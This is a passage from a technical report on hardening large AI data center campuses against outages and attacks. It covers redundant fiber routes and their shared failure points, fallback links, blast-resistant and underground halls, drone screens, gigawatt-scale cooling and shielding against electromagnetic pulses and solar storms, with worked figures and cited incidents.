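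On-site generation reduces a site's dependence on its main transformers if it connects on their low-voltage side. Gas engines and smaller turbines commonly produce power at around 13,800 volts, which the site can distribute directly or through smaller transformers that are easier to replace. If the generators instead feed the high-voltage side of the substation, losing the main transformers cuts off both the grid and the site's own power.

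## Separate fiber routes and what a site can do when cut off

A campus that generates its own power still needs outside fiber for all the data that enters or leaves. Losing that fiber can stop the chips within seconds or barely matter, depending on what the traffic is for.

### Which traffic can wait

The table uses the 2-trillion-parameter model from earlier examples, with 20-second steps. The serving figure assumes a million answers in progress at once, at 40 kilobits per second each.

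| Traffic | Gigabits per second | How long the site can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 40 | Seconds, unless other sites take the requests |
| Synchronizing with other sites at every step | 1,600 | Seconds |
| Synchronizing one fragment per step | 67 | Minutes, after which the site's separate work may be wasted |
| Copying a checkpoint off site every 33 minutes | 113 | Indefinitely, at growing risk |
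| Feeding in training text | 0.06 | Until the data stored on site runs out |
| Remote administration | Under 1 | Days or weeks, with engineers and spare parts on site |

A training run with all its chips on one campus can continue for a long time without outside traffic. Thirty trillion tokens of text take up 120 terabytes, so the operator can store the whole dataset on site before the run begins. Isolation then stops only off-site copying and remote control. The run can still recover from ordinary faults using local checkpoints, but if the campus burned down after ten days of isolation, at least ten days of work would be lost.

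Some training runs depend on outside services even though they look self-contained. In reinforcement learning, a model may practice on websites or tools that run elsewhere, and the cluster may rely on a distant server to check logins or release encryption keys. Microsoft had this problem when cable cuts congested the links to its South African cloud regions (Microsoft, 2024). Many customers used only local services, but some of those services made calls to other regions and failed. An operator can find such dependencies by disconnecting the site on purpose for a day, with engineers on hand.

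### How two contracts end in one trench

Operators can separate routes at several levels, and each leaves something that the routes may still share.

| What is separate | What it protects against | What the routes may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Building entrances | Fire or digging at one side of the building | The duct (buried pipe) under the street |
| Ducts | Damage to one duct | The trench, if the ducts lie side by side |
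| Rights of way, the strips of land where carriers may lay cable | An excavator, a landslide, a collapsed bridge | The carrier and its control software |
| Carriers | One company's faulty update or bankruptcy | Any of the physical parts |
| Exchange points, the buildings where networks meet | Fire or power failure in one building | The cables beyond it |
| Subsea systems | A fault in one cable | The landing area or a narrow strait |

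Buying from two carriers is the easiest of these steps, but it guarantees the least. A campus may buy its main line from one company and its backup from another that, on part of the route, owns no cable and leases fibers in the first company's duct. One excavator can then cut both lines. Routes that start out separate can also merge later, when a carrier moves a circuit to a different cable.

Geography also leads to cables being laid close together. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) assumes that long-distance fibers follow roads and railways because separate corridors are impractical. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) examined 68 undersea cable systems on 12 intercontinental corridors and found that 31 to 100% of cable pairs, depending on the corridor, come ashore within the same 25 km zone. A simple test for shared landing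 zones flagged ten of eleven pairs damaged together in 2024, but it cannot show whether the cables also run close together in mid-ocean.

Even a short shared stretch matters. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) cites an old industry figure of 4.39 cuts a year per 1,000 miles of cable, and a repair time of 12 hours. At those rates, a 500 km route suffers about 1.4 cuts and 16 hours of outage a year. Two such routes with independent failures are both out for only

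$$\frac{16.4^2}{8{,}760}\ \text{hours} \approx 2\ \text{minutes a year}$$

If they share a trench for 50 km, cuts in that stretch alone add 1.6 hours.

### Checking for shared segments

A shared-risk link group is a set of network links that a single event can break. To find such groups, the operator gets detailed route maps from the carrier and numbers every duct, bridge and building. If one route uses duct 12, bridge 3 and exchange 5, and the other uses duct 31, bridge 3 and exchange 8, both depend on bridge 3. For large networks, *ASCEND* (ValizadehAslani, Phatarpekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for layouts that reuse as few of these parts as possible.

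The maps may be wrong. *Buried Fiber-Optic Geolocalization with Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) notes that utility records often misplace cables, and uses the fiber as a row of vibration sensors to trace its true path. Timing the signal is a simpler check. Each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 102 km of fiber, according to Sahoo and Acharya. If a carrier sells a 400 km route and the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal is taking a shorter path. A round-trip time that matches the advertised length doesn't show that the route is separate, because two routes of equal length may still share a trench.

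Watching for simultaneous failures is of limited use. Sahoo and Acharya looked for networks that lost routes in the same minute during known cable incidents. None of the 12 pairs that should have matched did, while randomly shifted data produced matches 44% of the time.

US rules for carriers of 911 emergency calls offer a model for regular checks of fiber routes. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) recounts that the 2013 rules directed carriers to work toward removing single points of failure from critical circuits, label those circuits in their records, and audit the routes every year. Labels make technicians less likely to move a circuit onto the same cable as its backup. These rules don't cover data centers, so an AI company has to put similar duties into its contracts.

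The operator also has to test whether traffic moves to the backup. In April 2025, air traffic controllers for Newark airport lost radar for 90 seconds because a second data line did not take over when the first failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025).

### Cuts on land

On September 19, 2025, a contractor in Texas accidentally cut fiber lines that carried air traffic data for the Dallas airports. Aviation Week's *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions* reports that two cables were cut and that, according to the Federal Aviation Administration, one of the agency's contractors had failed to ensure that the backups worked. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that flights stopped for about five hours. American Airlines canceled more than 530 flights, and repairs continued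 overnight.

Users barely notice a fiber cut when a backup route is working. When a cut disabled a Texas university circuit on March 11, 2026, traffic continued on another path and crews fixed the cable by the next morning, according to Texas A&M Technology Services' *TTDN* (2026).

A site that loses one fiber route has less protection until the repair is finished. The Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Order Issuing Findings and Closing Investigation* (2025) describes how a contractor cut a carrier's backup route in Minneapolis in August 2023. Thirty hours later, before it was repaired, another contractor cut the main route in Omaha. Many Nebraskans could not reach 911 for about ten hours. The first cut had also blocked automatic alarms, which delayed the first warnings by about an hour. If the first repair had taken the textbook 12 hours, the backup would have been working when the main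 route was cut.

### Cuts at sea

Subsea repairs take far longer, because a ship has to reach the fault, sometimes with a permit from a hostile government. In 2024, a ship damaged in a Houthi attack dragged its anchor across three Red Sea cables, and repairs took six months, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026). Of four Red Sea cables damaged in September 2025, three were back in service after five months, and the fourth was still out in March 2026. But a cable that broke 1,450 km from Zafarana, Egypt, in March 2025 was working again in about three weeks, according to Gulf News (2025).

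Rerouting, by contrast, took Microsoft less than two days in September 2025. The company warned of delays early on September 6 (Techzine, 2025) and reported the next day that it had resolved them by sending traffic over other paths (The Maritime Executive, 2025). Rerouting this quickly requires spare capacity on the other paths. Several faults at once can use up that capacity and overwhelm the repair fleet. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, count about 22 repair ships worldwide for 150 to 200 faults a year, and note that some belong to a company under Chinese state control.

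The South African outage shows how a well-designed network can run out of spare capacity. Four separate subsea systems served Microsoft's regions there, and any one was meant to be enough. The Red Sea cuts of February 24, 2024 removed the east-coast capacity, and customers noticed nothing. On March 14, an undersea earthquake or mudslide broke several cables off the west coast. A part in a Microsoft router then failed. That would normally have had no effect, but this time the remaining path became congested.

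Microsoft moved a traffic-handling service out of the region within 90 minutes, then throttled other traffic. Performance improved in the evening as offices closed and worsened again the next morning. Customers had problems for about 24 hours. Microsoft had requested extra capacity on February 5, after news reports of danger in the Red Sea, but the first emergency capacity did not arrive until March 17.

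### A site that loses two of four routes

Suppose a campus has four fiber routes of 100 gigabits per second each. It trains its own 2-trillion-parameter model on most of its chips, hosts one learner for another training run of the same size, serves users, and collects video for a future run. The operator leaves a tenth of each route's capacity free because full links lose packets.

| Gigabits per second | Four routes | Two routes | One route |
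|---|---|---|---|
| Usable capacity | 360 | 180 | 90 |
| Remote administration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The learner's fragments | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Serving users | 40 | 40 | Moved to other sites |
| Checkpoint copies | 113 | 72 | 22 |
| Video for a future run | 20 | Suspended | Suspended |

With two routes left, the operator first suspends the video, because nobody needs it yet, and then slows the checkpoint copies, which take 52 minutes each instead of 33. If the campus were then destroyed, its own run would lose up to 104 minutes of work instead of 66. With one route left, the maximum loss rises to almost six hours. The training chips keep working at full speed in all three cases.

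If the cause of the cuts also threatens the campus, as a flood or a war might, the operator should send a fresh checkpoint before anything else. Sending it takes 21 minutes over two routes with everything else paused.

A synchronous run across several sites has much less slack. If a site had four routes of 500 gigabits per second each and lost two, the 4-terabyte gradient would take 32 seconds to send over the remaining 1,000 gigabits per second, which is longer than a 20-second step. All the sites would have to slow down. If the run has three or more equal sites, the others would do better to continue without the damaged one, provided the software allows it.

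An operator that wants to keep everything running after losing k of n equal routes has to buy n/(n − k) times the capacity it uses. With four routes, it needs a third more capacity than it uses to survive one loss, twice as much to survive two, and four times as much to survive three. Windstream, a US carrier, chose the strictest standard, surviving the loss of all but one route, in a settlement with Nebraska's regulator. North Platte Post (2024) reports that it agreed to add a third path able to carry all its traffic in the state if the other two fail.

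### When all the fiber is gone

The capacities below are typical of commercial equipment. The last column shows how long each method takes to move the 28-terabyte checkpoint.

| Fallback | Capacity | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellite terminal | 40 megabits per second upward | 65 days |
| Large satellite gateway | Up to 10 gigabits per second | 6 hours |
| Microwave, hops of 30 to 50 km | About 1 gigabit per second | 2.6 days |
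| High-frequency microwave, hops of a few km | Up to 10 gigabits per second | 6 hours |
| Ten 30-terabyte drives, 12 hours door to door | 56 gigabits per second on average | 12 hours |

A small satellite terminal can carry alarms, logs and typed commands, though not checkpoints, so every large site should have one. Large satellite gateways are scarce, and a site would have to arrange one in advance. Microwave is most useful for crossing a gap, such as between the campus and working fiber beyond a washed-out bridge. Microwave links need towers in sight of each other, and heavy rain weakens the high-frequency ones.

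When a site is cut off, drives sent by courier can carry by far the most data, as long as the roads are open and the checkpoint is encrypted. Shipping drives doesn't work for keeping a learner synchronized or serving users, though, so those jobs have to move to other sites or stop.

### The price of another route

Epoch AI estimates that burying long-distance fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, plus $6,700 per kilometer for a cable with about 120 pairs of fibers. A new 500 km route would cost about $30 million, or 0.3% of the roughly $9 billion that a gigawatt campus costs without chips. The estimate excludes the amplifiers that a long route needs every 80 km or so, and is based on a route along major highways, where other carriers' cables may already lie. A route away from those cables probably costs more, and permits can delay it.

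Burying cable protects it from much of the weather. *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025) recorded no damage to a 28 km underground network during a month of flooding around Porto Alegre, Brazil. Aerial cables broke, and repairs took longer because electrical storms made it unsafe to climb the poles.

Every added connection is also another route for breaking in and for sending out stolen model weights. The operator has to encrypt and monitor each one, including the satellite terminal that staff use only in emergencies. Any limit on outgoing data should apply to the total across all links, since four links that each had the full limit would let out four times as much.

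## Underground and blast-resistant buildings

Spare power, cooling and fiber are of little use if an explosion wrecks the data halls. Builders can protect a site with anything from nets over the cooling yard to chambers deep in rock. Heavier protection stops larger weapons, but it costs more and makes heat harder to remove.

### What an explosion does to a building

A high explosive releases its energy so quickly that it sends a shock wave through the air. The National Research Council's *Blast Effects on Buildings and People* (2003) describes the damage in three stages. The wave first breaks windows and parts of the facade. It then enters the building and can push floor slabs upward, although they are built to carry downward loads. Finally, the whole frame shakes as in a short, violent earthquake. A blast of wind follows the shock wave and throws debris, and a very large explosion also shakes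 the building through the ground. In a liquid-cooled hall, fragments can cut hoses and shaking can pull pipe joints apart, so leaks may ruin racks that the blast did not damage.

The load a blast puts on a wall depends on the peak pressure and on the impulse, which is the pressure added up over its duration. A blast wave that hits a wall head-on is amplified by a factor of 2 to 10 or more, according to *BIPS 05*, a US guide to protecting buildings.

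Engineers compare explosions by their scaled distance,

$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

where R is the standoff, the distance from the explosion to the structure, and W is the size of the charge. Explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure. In the tables of *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military handbook, a charge of 227 kg at 60.2 meters and one of 1,818 kg at 121 meters both produce 2.3 pounds per square inch, or about 16 kilopascals:

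$$\frac{60.2}{227^{1/3}} \approx \frac{121}{1{,}818^{1/3}} \approx 9.9$$

Doubling the standoff lowers the peak pressure as much as cutting the charge to an eighth. A charge eight times larger and twice as far away therefore produces the same peak pressure, but its blast lasts about twice as long, so its impulse is about twice as great.

Heavy walls resist impulse better than light ones. The handbook's figures imply that a blast pressure of 16 kilopascals roughly doubles to 32 on a wall facing the explosion. If the pressure falls steadily to zero over 0.04 seconds, the impulse is 640 pascal-seconds. Dividing this by the wall's mass per square meter gives the speed at which a loose wall would start to move. That speed is 21 meters per second for a light metal panel of 30 kg per square meter, and about 0.5 meters per second for half a meter of concrete at 1,200 kg per square meter. Real walls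 have supports and bend before they break, but the light panel still has far more energy to absorb.

The main public design manual is the US Department of Defense's *UFC 3-340-02 Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions*, written for plants and storage sites that handle explosives. Deschambault and Zehrt's *Comparison of US Blast Design Guidance Documents* explains that private engineers can use the manual, and that it recommends designing for a charge 20% larger than expected. One of its four protection categories covers equipment. For people, the safety rules behind the manual set a limit of 2.3 pounds per square inch, the pressure in the example above. A companion manual on military weapons, UFC 3-340-01, is restricted to US government agencies and their contractors because it contains sensitive weapons data. A private builder can therefore use public methods to design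 against an accident or a vehicle bomb, but probably needs a government's help to design against a bomb from an aircraft.

### Screens against small drones

A large campus can keep trucks far from its halls with vehicle barriers and inspections, but drones can fly over the barriers. Aviation law severely limits what owners may do to stop a drone in the air, according to Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026), so they mostly have to rely on physical barriers.

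The *Guide for Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026) from JIATF 401, a US military task force on small drones, recommends netting or tensioned cables over power equipment and other high-risk areas. It also suggests hardened roofs and, in limited zones, wire or fishing line. Even modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones.

A screen helps even if the drone explodes when it hits the screen. Moving the explosion from half a meter to 3 meters away makes the scaled distance six times larger, which lowers the peak pressure as much as making the charge 216 times smaller. Fragments lose much less of their force over that distance. Defence24 describes cable screens at Russian refineries that are meant to stop drones before they reach the fuel tanks but do not resist fragments.

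Russia has used such screens widely, with mixed results. Khomenko's *Russian Company Reveals New Improvised KOZ-U-Sh Anti-Drone System* reports that one manufacturer has produced about 150 steel frames with cables and mesh. Militarnyi's *Anti-drone nets saved Russian oil depot* describes one success and an attack in the Belgorod region that hit fuel tanks behind mesh. Without a count of all attacks on screened sites, these cases don't show how often screens work.

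At a data center, screens are most useful over the cooling yard, where a solid roof would block the airflow. Fragments can easily puncture the thin coils that release the heat, so the yard also needs walls between groups of coolers. Gabions, which are wire cages filled with rock or sand, are a cheap way to build these walls. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks*, Britain's security authority, the NPSA, expects vents and ducts to need grills and cages. Facilitiesnet's *Vulnerabilities Loom for Data Center Security* recommends giving substations, generators, fuel tanks and cooling plants the same attention as the main hall.

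### Reinforced concrete and compartments

The best evidence on larger drones comes from Ukraine's electricity grid. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) describes three levels of protection. The first uses gabions and sandbags to stop debris, the second uses concrete structures around transformers, and the third is meant to withstand direct missile strikes. Substations cover 20 to 70 hectares, which is too large an area to enclose, so the grid operator Ukrenergo protects the most critical equipment first.

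The second level appears to work well against drones. Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament in January 2026 that some of the concrete structures had withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026). In Komersant's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability*, energy expert Kharchenko describes a site that kept operating after six Shahed drones flew at it in one night. Both are favorable anecdotes, and neither gives a failure rate. The International Energy Agency credits the barriers, together with air defense, with repelling some attacks.

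The shelters are cheap for what they protect. Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* quotes Shmyhal as saying that a shelter costs less than a Patriot interceptor missile, which he prices at about $3 million. Aris (2026) reports in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* that Ukrenergo had spent about $300 million covering more than half its transformers by the end of 2025. If it covered 90 transformers, each shelter cost about $3.3 million.

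Estimates of how many transformers have shelters vary. In November 2025, a former head of Ukrenergo counted more than 70 out of 160 to 180, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025). Two months later, Shmyhal said that nearly every substation had second-level protection. A substation can have several transformers, which may explain part of the difference. A year after the first count, the member of parliament Serhii Nahorniak still put the share at one third. In *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) ("Only a third of transformers are in sarcophagi"), he says that Russian drones now avoid the concrete and hit transformers protected only by gabions. If a data center has strong halls but an open cooling yard, attackers could similarly hit the yard instead.

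Concrete boxes suit transformers partly because transformers give off little heat. A transformer that carries 250 MW and loses half a percent of it produces 1.25 MW of heat. A 250 MW computing hall turns all its power into heat, so it needs about 200 times as much cooling capacity.

Weight is an obstacle to hardening existing buildings. Half a meter of concrete adds 1.2 tons per square meter, several times what a light warehouse-style roof can carry. A shelter over a building with such a roof would need its own columns and foundations, and construction might take the chips offline for months. In a new building, designers can plan for the extra load from the start.

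Concrete walls inside the building limit the damage if the roof fails. If a drone gets into one hall of a 1,000 MW campus with 20 halls of 50 MW, the operator loses 5% of the chips, provided the fire, smoke and water stay in that hall. Each hall needs its own drains as well as fire walls, since firefighting water caused some of the damage at Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

A sealed compartment makes an explosion inside it worse. The shock wave bounces off the walls, and hot gases that cannot escape keep pressing on them much longer. Designers of explosives plants add lightweight panels that blow out and release the gas in a safe direction. Similar panels could protect the rest of a data center from an explosion in a battery room or fuel store, but they would be a weak spot against an attack from outside.

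### Burial and its limits

Soil stops fragments well, but a three-meter layer weighs about 5.4 tons per square meter, so a buried hall needs thick slabs and closely spaced columns. Soil also confines an explosion, so a bomb that bursts underground beside a wall loads it more heavily than one that bursts in the air at the same distance. Military engineers often lay a concrete slab near the surface to make a bomb explode before it reaches the soil beside the wall.

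UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with Shaheds up to 20 times* describes Ukraine's third level of protection as underground structures of 10,000 square meters, with many layers of concrete, that cost billions of hryvnias (a billion was worth about $24 million). Workers build them beside existing substations and then install new equipment inside. Kharchenko estimates that protecting a substation this way costs three to four times as much as the equipment, and believes the government has abandoned the idea. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* reports that work started at 22 substations but will finish at only one or two, as an experiment. Aris reports that Ukrenergo completed its first underground substation in 2026 and was building a second, at tens of millions of dollars each.

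Burying only small, vital equipment is cheaper. Nahorniak says Ukrenergo has built three underground buildings for the relays that control and protect a substation, and wants one at each of its 84 substations. A data center could similarly bury its control room, network core and checkpoint storage, which together need a tiny fraction of the campus's power and cooling. These rooms could also hold shielding against electromagnetic pulses.

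Deep rock protects against most bombs, but a few weapons can penetrate far into the ground. The American GBU-28, which weighs about 5,000 pounds, can penetrate 6 meters of concrete or 30 meters of earth, according to public sources. The largest, the GBU-57, weighs about 30,000 pounds and is usually reported to reach 60 meters. Sources often give that figure without naming the material, and hard rock stops a bomb much sooner than soil does, so the figure does not establish a safe depth.

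On June 22, 2025, US aircraft dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. International Atomic Energy Agency head Rafael Grossi expected very significant damage because the centrifuges there are extremely sensitive to vibration. An early US intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. These estimates cover the whole program, which also lost other sites, so they don't show what happened inside Fordow's halls.

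Fordow therefore does not show whether 80 or 90 meters of rock is enough. Grossi's reasoning suggests that equipment can break even if the chamber holds. Servers have no rotors spinning at centrifuge speeds, but their coolant joints, power connections and fiber are vulnerable to shaking. Spring-mounted floors and flexible pipe joints would reduce the damage. Few countries have weapons or aircraft of this kind, so deep rock is very strong protection against everyone else, though it does not shield the power lines, fiber and cooling equipment outside.

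### Removing a gigawatt of heat

Water that carries away a heat load P while warming by ΔT has to flow at the rate

$$Q = \frac{P}{\rho c\,\Delta T} = \frac{10^9}{4.2\times10^6 \times 10} \approx 24\ \text{cubic meters per second}$$

for 1 gigawatt and a rise of 10 degrees. At 2 meters per second, that fills a pipe almost 4 meters across, and the return flow needs another. Carrying the same heat with air would take about 83,000 cubic meters per second. At 10 meters per second, it would need a tunnel 91 meters wide and 91 meters high. A large underground site can therefore be practical only with liquid cooling, which AI chips already use.

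Cool rock does little to cool an underground data hall, although Semafor reports low underground temperatures as an advantage. Granite 20 degrees cooler than the hall absorbs only about 18 watts per square meter after a month, because the rock nearest the hall warms up. At that rate, a complex with 100,000 square meters of rock walls and ceilings would lose less than 2 MW to the rock. The rest of the heat has to go to the outside air, a river, a lake or the sea.

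Depth adds little to the energy needed to pump cooling water in a closed loop, because the weight of the water going down balances that of the water coming up, so the pumps only have to overcome friction. But every 100 meters of depth adds about 10 atmospheres of pressure at the bottom. Heat exchangers can separate the deep, high-pressure loop from the one that reaches the chips, but each exchanger makes the chips' coolant a few degrees warmer.

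The table gives approximate penalties for 1 gigawatt of heat. It assumes that pumps are 80% efficient and fans 70%.

| Measure | What it involves | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long pipes and heat exchangers | Friction of 3 times atmospheric pressure | 9 MW for pumps |
| Protected air intakes | Concrete baffles that cost 100 pascals of air pressure | 12 MW for fans |
| Chillers, where the weather is too warm to cool without them | Removing 5 units of heat per unit of electricity | 200 MW |
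| One hour of stored cold water | A tank of 86,000 cubic meters, warming by 10 degrees | Small once the tank is cold |
| One hour of stored ice | 12,000 cubic meters of ice | About 330 megawatt-hours each time the ice is made |

Baffles make the air turn corners before it reaches the coolers, so fragments and blast waves have no straight path to them. Blast valves, which snap shut when the pressure rises, work well on the smaller ducts that supply people and generators. The main cooling air would need thousands of square meters of valve openings, so it is more realistic to accept that an attack may destroy some coolers and to build spares elsewhere.

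Duplicating the heat-rejection plant doubles the equipment but can save electricity. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so two plants running at half speed together use about a quarter of the fan power of one at full speed. If one plant is lost, the other speeds up and carries the whole load. The plants need separate yards and pipes. Building three plants, each able to carry half the load, also protects against the loss of one but requires only 50% more equipment than a single full-size plant.

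Stored chilled water or ice can cool the chips while the operator switches to another cooling plant or shuts down in an orderly way. Cooling a gigawatt data center for an hour takes a tank of chilled water the size of 34 Olympic swimming pools, though ice needs much less space. No practical store would keep a gigawatt running for weeks after the loss of all surface equipment, so the operator would have to turn off most of the chips.

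Cooling water can flood an underground site. If the main pipe draws from a lake or sea that is higher than the halls, and the pipe breaks, the full flow of 24 cubic meters per second would cover 100,000 square meters of floor to a depth of 1 meter in about 70 minutes. The site needs automatic valves at the entrance, watertight doors and drainage pumps on protected power.

Generators also need air, and their fuel is a fire risk in a confined space. DatacenterDynamics' *Growing underground* describes a data center in a mine whose operator had to partly dismantle new generators to fit them under a 25-foot ceiling. The site stores about 12,000 gallons of fuel, which would supply a one-gigawatt load for about 10 minutes. At a large underground site, the generators would probably have to stand outside, behind their own walls.

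### Data centers in bunkers and mines

Underground data centers have existed for decades, but mostly on a small scale. Most of them reuse caves, mines and military shelters, according to Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026). The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs one, Pionen, in a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm. Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square meters) of data center space in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Companies in Switzerland use old army bunkers in the Alps, largely for backups and secure hosting.

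The Lefdal mine in Norway comes closest to the size of an AI campus. *How a mountain side retired mine is a perfect home* reports that the data center is 150 meters inside a mountain. Cold water from a nearby fjord cools the data center, so it does not need large cooling towers.

| Site | Floor space | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pionen | About 1,200 square meters | About 1.5 MW of backup generation |
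| Swiss army bunkers | Often thousands of square meters | Probably a few megawatts each |
| Survival Condo's converted missile silo in Kansas | About 5,000 square meters, mostly homes | Probably a few megawatts at most |
| Lefdal | 120,000 square meters (operator's figure for the full mine) | 200 MW (operator's figure) |
| A gigawatt AI campus | About 100,000 square meters for the halls | 1,000 MW for computing alone |

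Pionen's generators could power at most 15 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. A gigawatt campus needs up to 10,000 of them. If each rack takes 5 square meters, including its share of the aisles, and pumps and electrical equipment double the total, the halls would cover about 100,000 square meters. A mine as large as Lefdal has enough floor space, but it would need at least five times the power and cooling that Lefdal's operator advertises.

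The silo is an even poorer model. Semafor reports that Survival Condo offers bunkers modeled on Cold War missile silos, 200 feet deep with concrete walls nine feet thick. The cheapest version with data center space costs $45 million and has four floors for computers, only one of which is ready for use at the start. The company says such a site could run independently for at least a few years. That may be plausible for a few racks and a small staff, but not for a load that needs millions of liters of diesel a day. The bunker builders that Semafor interviewed cited no completed projects.

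### Can a large AI site go underground?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily, which leaves them vulnerable to conventional attack. Nobody has yet built a one-gigawatt underground site, although the United Arab Emirates plans underground halls. The argument holds for the heat-rejection plant but is weaker for the halls, because dense racks fit into a small space and water can carry their heat to the surface using about 1% of the site's power.

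Cost estimates come mainly from people who sell underground space. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo, who puts a new underground data center in the US at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost of building on the surface. At that price, 100,000 square meters would cost about $2.2 billion, which is $1.1 billion more than on the surface, or an extra $1.1 million per megawatt. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the average cost of an ordinary data center at about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, so burying the halls would add roughly 10%. Hall's price comes from much smaller projects and may not hold at this scale.

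Two mine operators make the opposite claim in Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly. Why not bury them all?*, saying that building in a mine is faster and cheaper because the rock already provides the outer shell. They too have space to sell, but both claims can be true, since one is about digging a new bunker and the other about using an existing cavern. Suitable caverns near a gigawatt of power and enough cooling water are rare. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* adds that underground sites need more humidity control and are hard to expand.

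Building underground may cost more in delay than in construction. Hall estimates that an underground facility takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for one on the surface. As with a late grid connection, opening a gigawatt site a year later means forgoing at least $10 billion, about nine times the extra cost of underground halls.

A direct hit on a surface hall destroys the chips, which usually cost more than the rest of the site, but the same hit above a deep hall may not. If a strike destroys only the cooling yard and substation, the chips survive whether the halls are buried or on the surface. If the chips survive, the operator could replace the coolers and transformers and restart, possibly within months if spares were in storage. Without spares, replacing the transformers alone could take years, and the chips would be out of date by the time they ran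 again.

A smaller underground cluster is another partial option. A 100 MW cluster near cold water would need only 2.4 cubic meters of water per second, and its halls would fit in a tenth of the space. It could keep important services running if the main campus were lost, but training would be slow. In the 90-day example, a prepared cluster with a tenth of the chips would not finish until day 363.

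Partial protection above ground is more practical for most operators. They can build new halls with concrete roofs and fire compartments, pile earth against the outer walls, put screens over several separate cooling yards, and bury the control room and checkpoint storage. Copies in other regions protect checkpoints more cheaply, as the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu tells Jones, but they do not protect the chips.

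## Protection against electromagnetic pulse and solar storms

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can send out a burst of radio energy strong enough to damage electronics across much of a continent, with no blast on the ground. Thick concrete that stops fragments only weakens this burst. Engineers call the burst and the slower disturbances after it a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). Severe solar storms resemble only the slowest part of HEMP but happen far more often.

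### How each threat reaches a campus

The fast part, E1, begins when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules high in the atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, causing the electrons to radiate a pulse toward the ground. Horton (2019), of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives a peak of 50,000 volts per meter at the worst-hit location, with a rise time of 2.5 nanoseconds. The pulse ends within a microsecond.

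Long wires act as antennas for E1. The US government's main public guide, CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), estimates worst-case surges of about 300,000 volts on overhead power lines and 20,000 volts on cables inside an unshielded building. Manufacturers typically test data ports with 500-volt pulses.

E2, the intermediate part of the pulse, resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike, so lightning protection mostly covers it unless E1 has already destroyed the surge protectors.

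E3 starts after about a second and lasts for minutes. The fireball first pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside, and then a patch of heated, electrically charged air rises through the field. Both change the magnetic field at the ground, which creates an electric field in the soil. This electric field is tens of volts per kilometer, far too weak to harm a server directly, but it adds up to thousands of volts over a 100 km power line. A solar storm has a similar, usually weaker effect that lasts much longer. It begins when a cloud of charged gas from the Sun, called a coronal mass ejection, hits the Earth's magnetic field.

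A microwave weapon is a powerful radio source aimed at a building from nearby. Its waves can be much shorter than those of E1, so they fit through smaller gaps. The field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a fence that keeps the weapon 500 meters from the halls instead of 50 cuts the field there to a tenth.

| Threat | Duration | Most exposed parts of a campus |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under a microsecond | Servers, UPS electronics, pump and generator controls, anything on a long copper cable |
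| E2 | Up to about 10 milliseconds | Overhead lines and the equipment connected to them |
| E3 | Minutes | Main transformers; the undersea cables that serve the site |
| Solar storm | Hours to days | The same as E3 |
| Microwave weapon | As long as the source transmits | Electronics in the nearest buildings |

E1's effect on a rack of AI chips is hard to predict. CISA's damage maps assume that generic equipment on a 30-meter Ethernet cable malfunctions at 5 amperes and breaks at 10. An AI rack has mostly short copper links inside a metal cabinet and fiber between cabinets, which should help, but its power supplies and coolant sensors connect to longer wires. A pulse could also cause errors without stopping the chips, so after any suspected pulse the operator should go back to a checkpoint saved before it.

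### A metal enclosure and its openings

The surest protection is a continuous metal box around the equipment. The pulse drives currents in the metal, and these cancel most of the field inside. Engineers express the reduction in decibels:

$$\text{shielding} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{E_{\text{outside}}}{E_{\text{inside}}}$$

Every 20 decibels of shielding divides the field by 10, so 80 decibels reduces 50,000 volts per meter to 5, while 30 decibels reduces it to about 1,600. CISA notes claims by Russian sources that special weapons could reach 200,000 volts per meter, which 80 decibels would reduce to 20.

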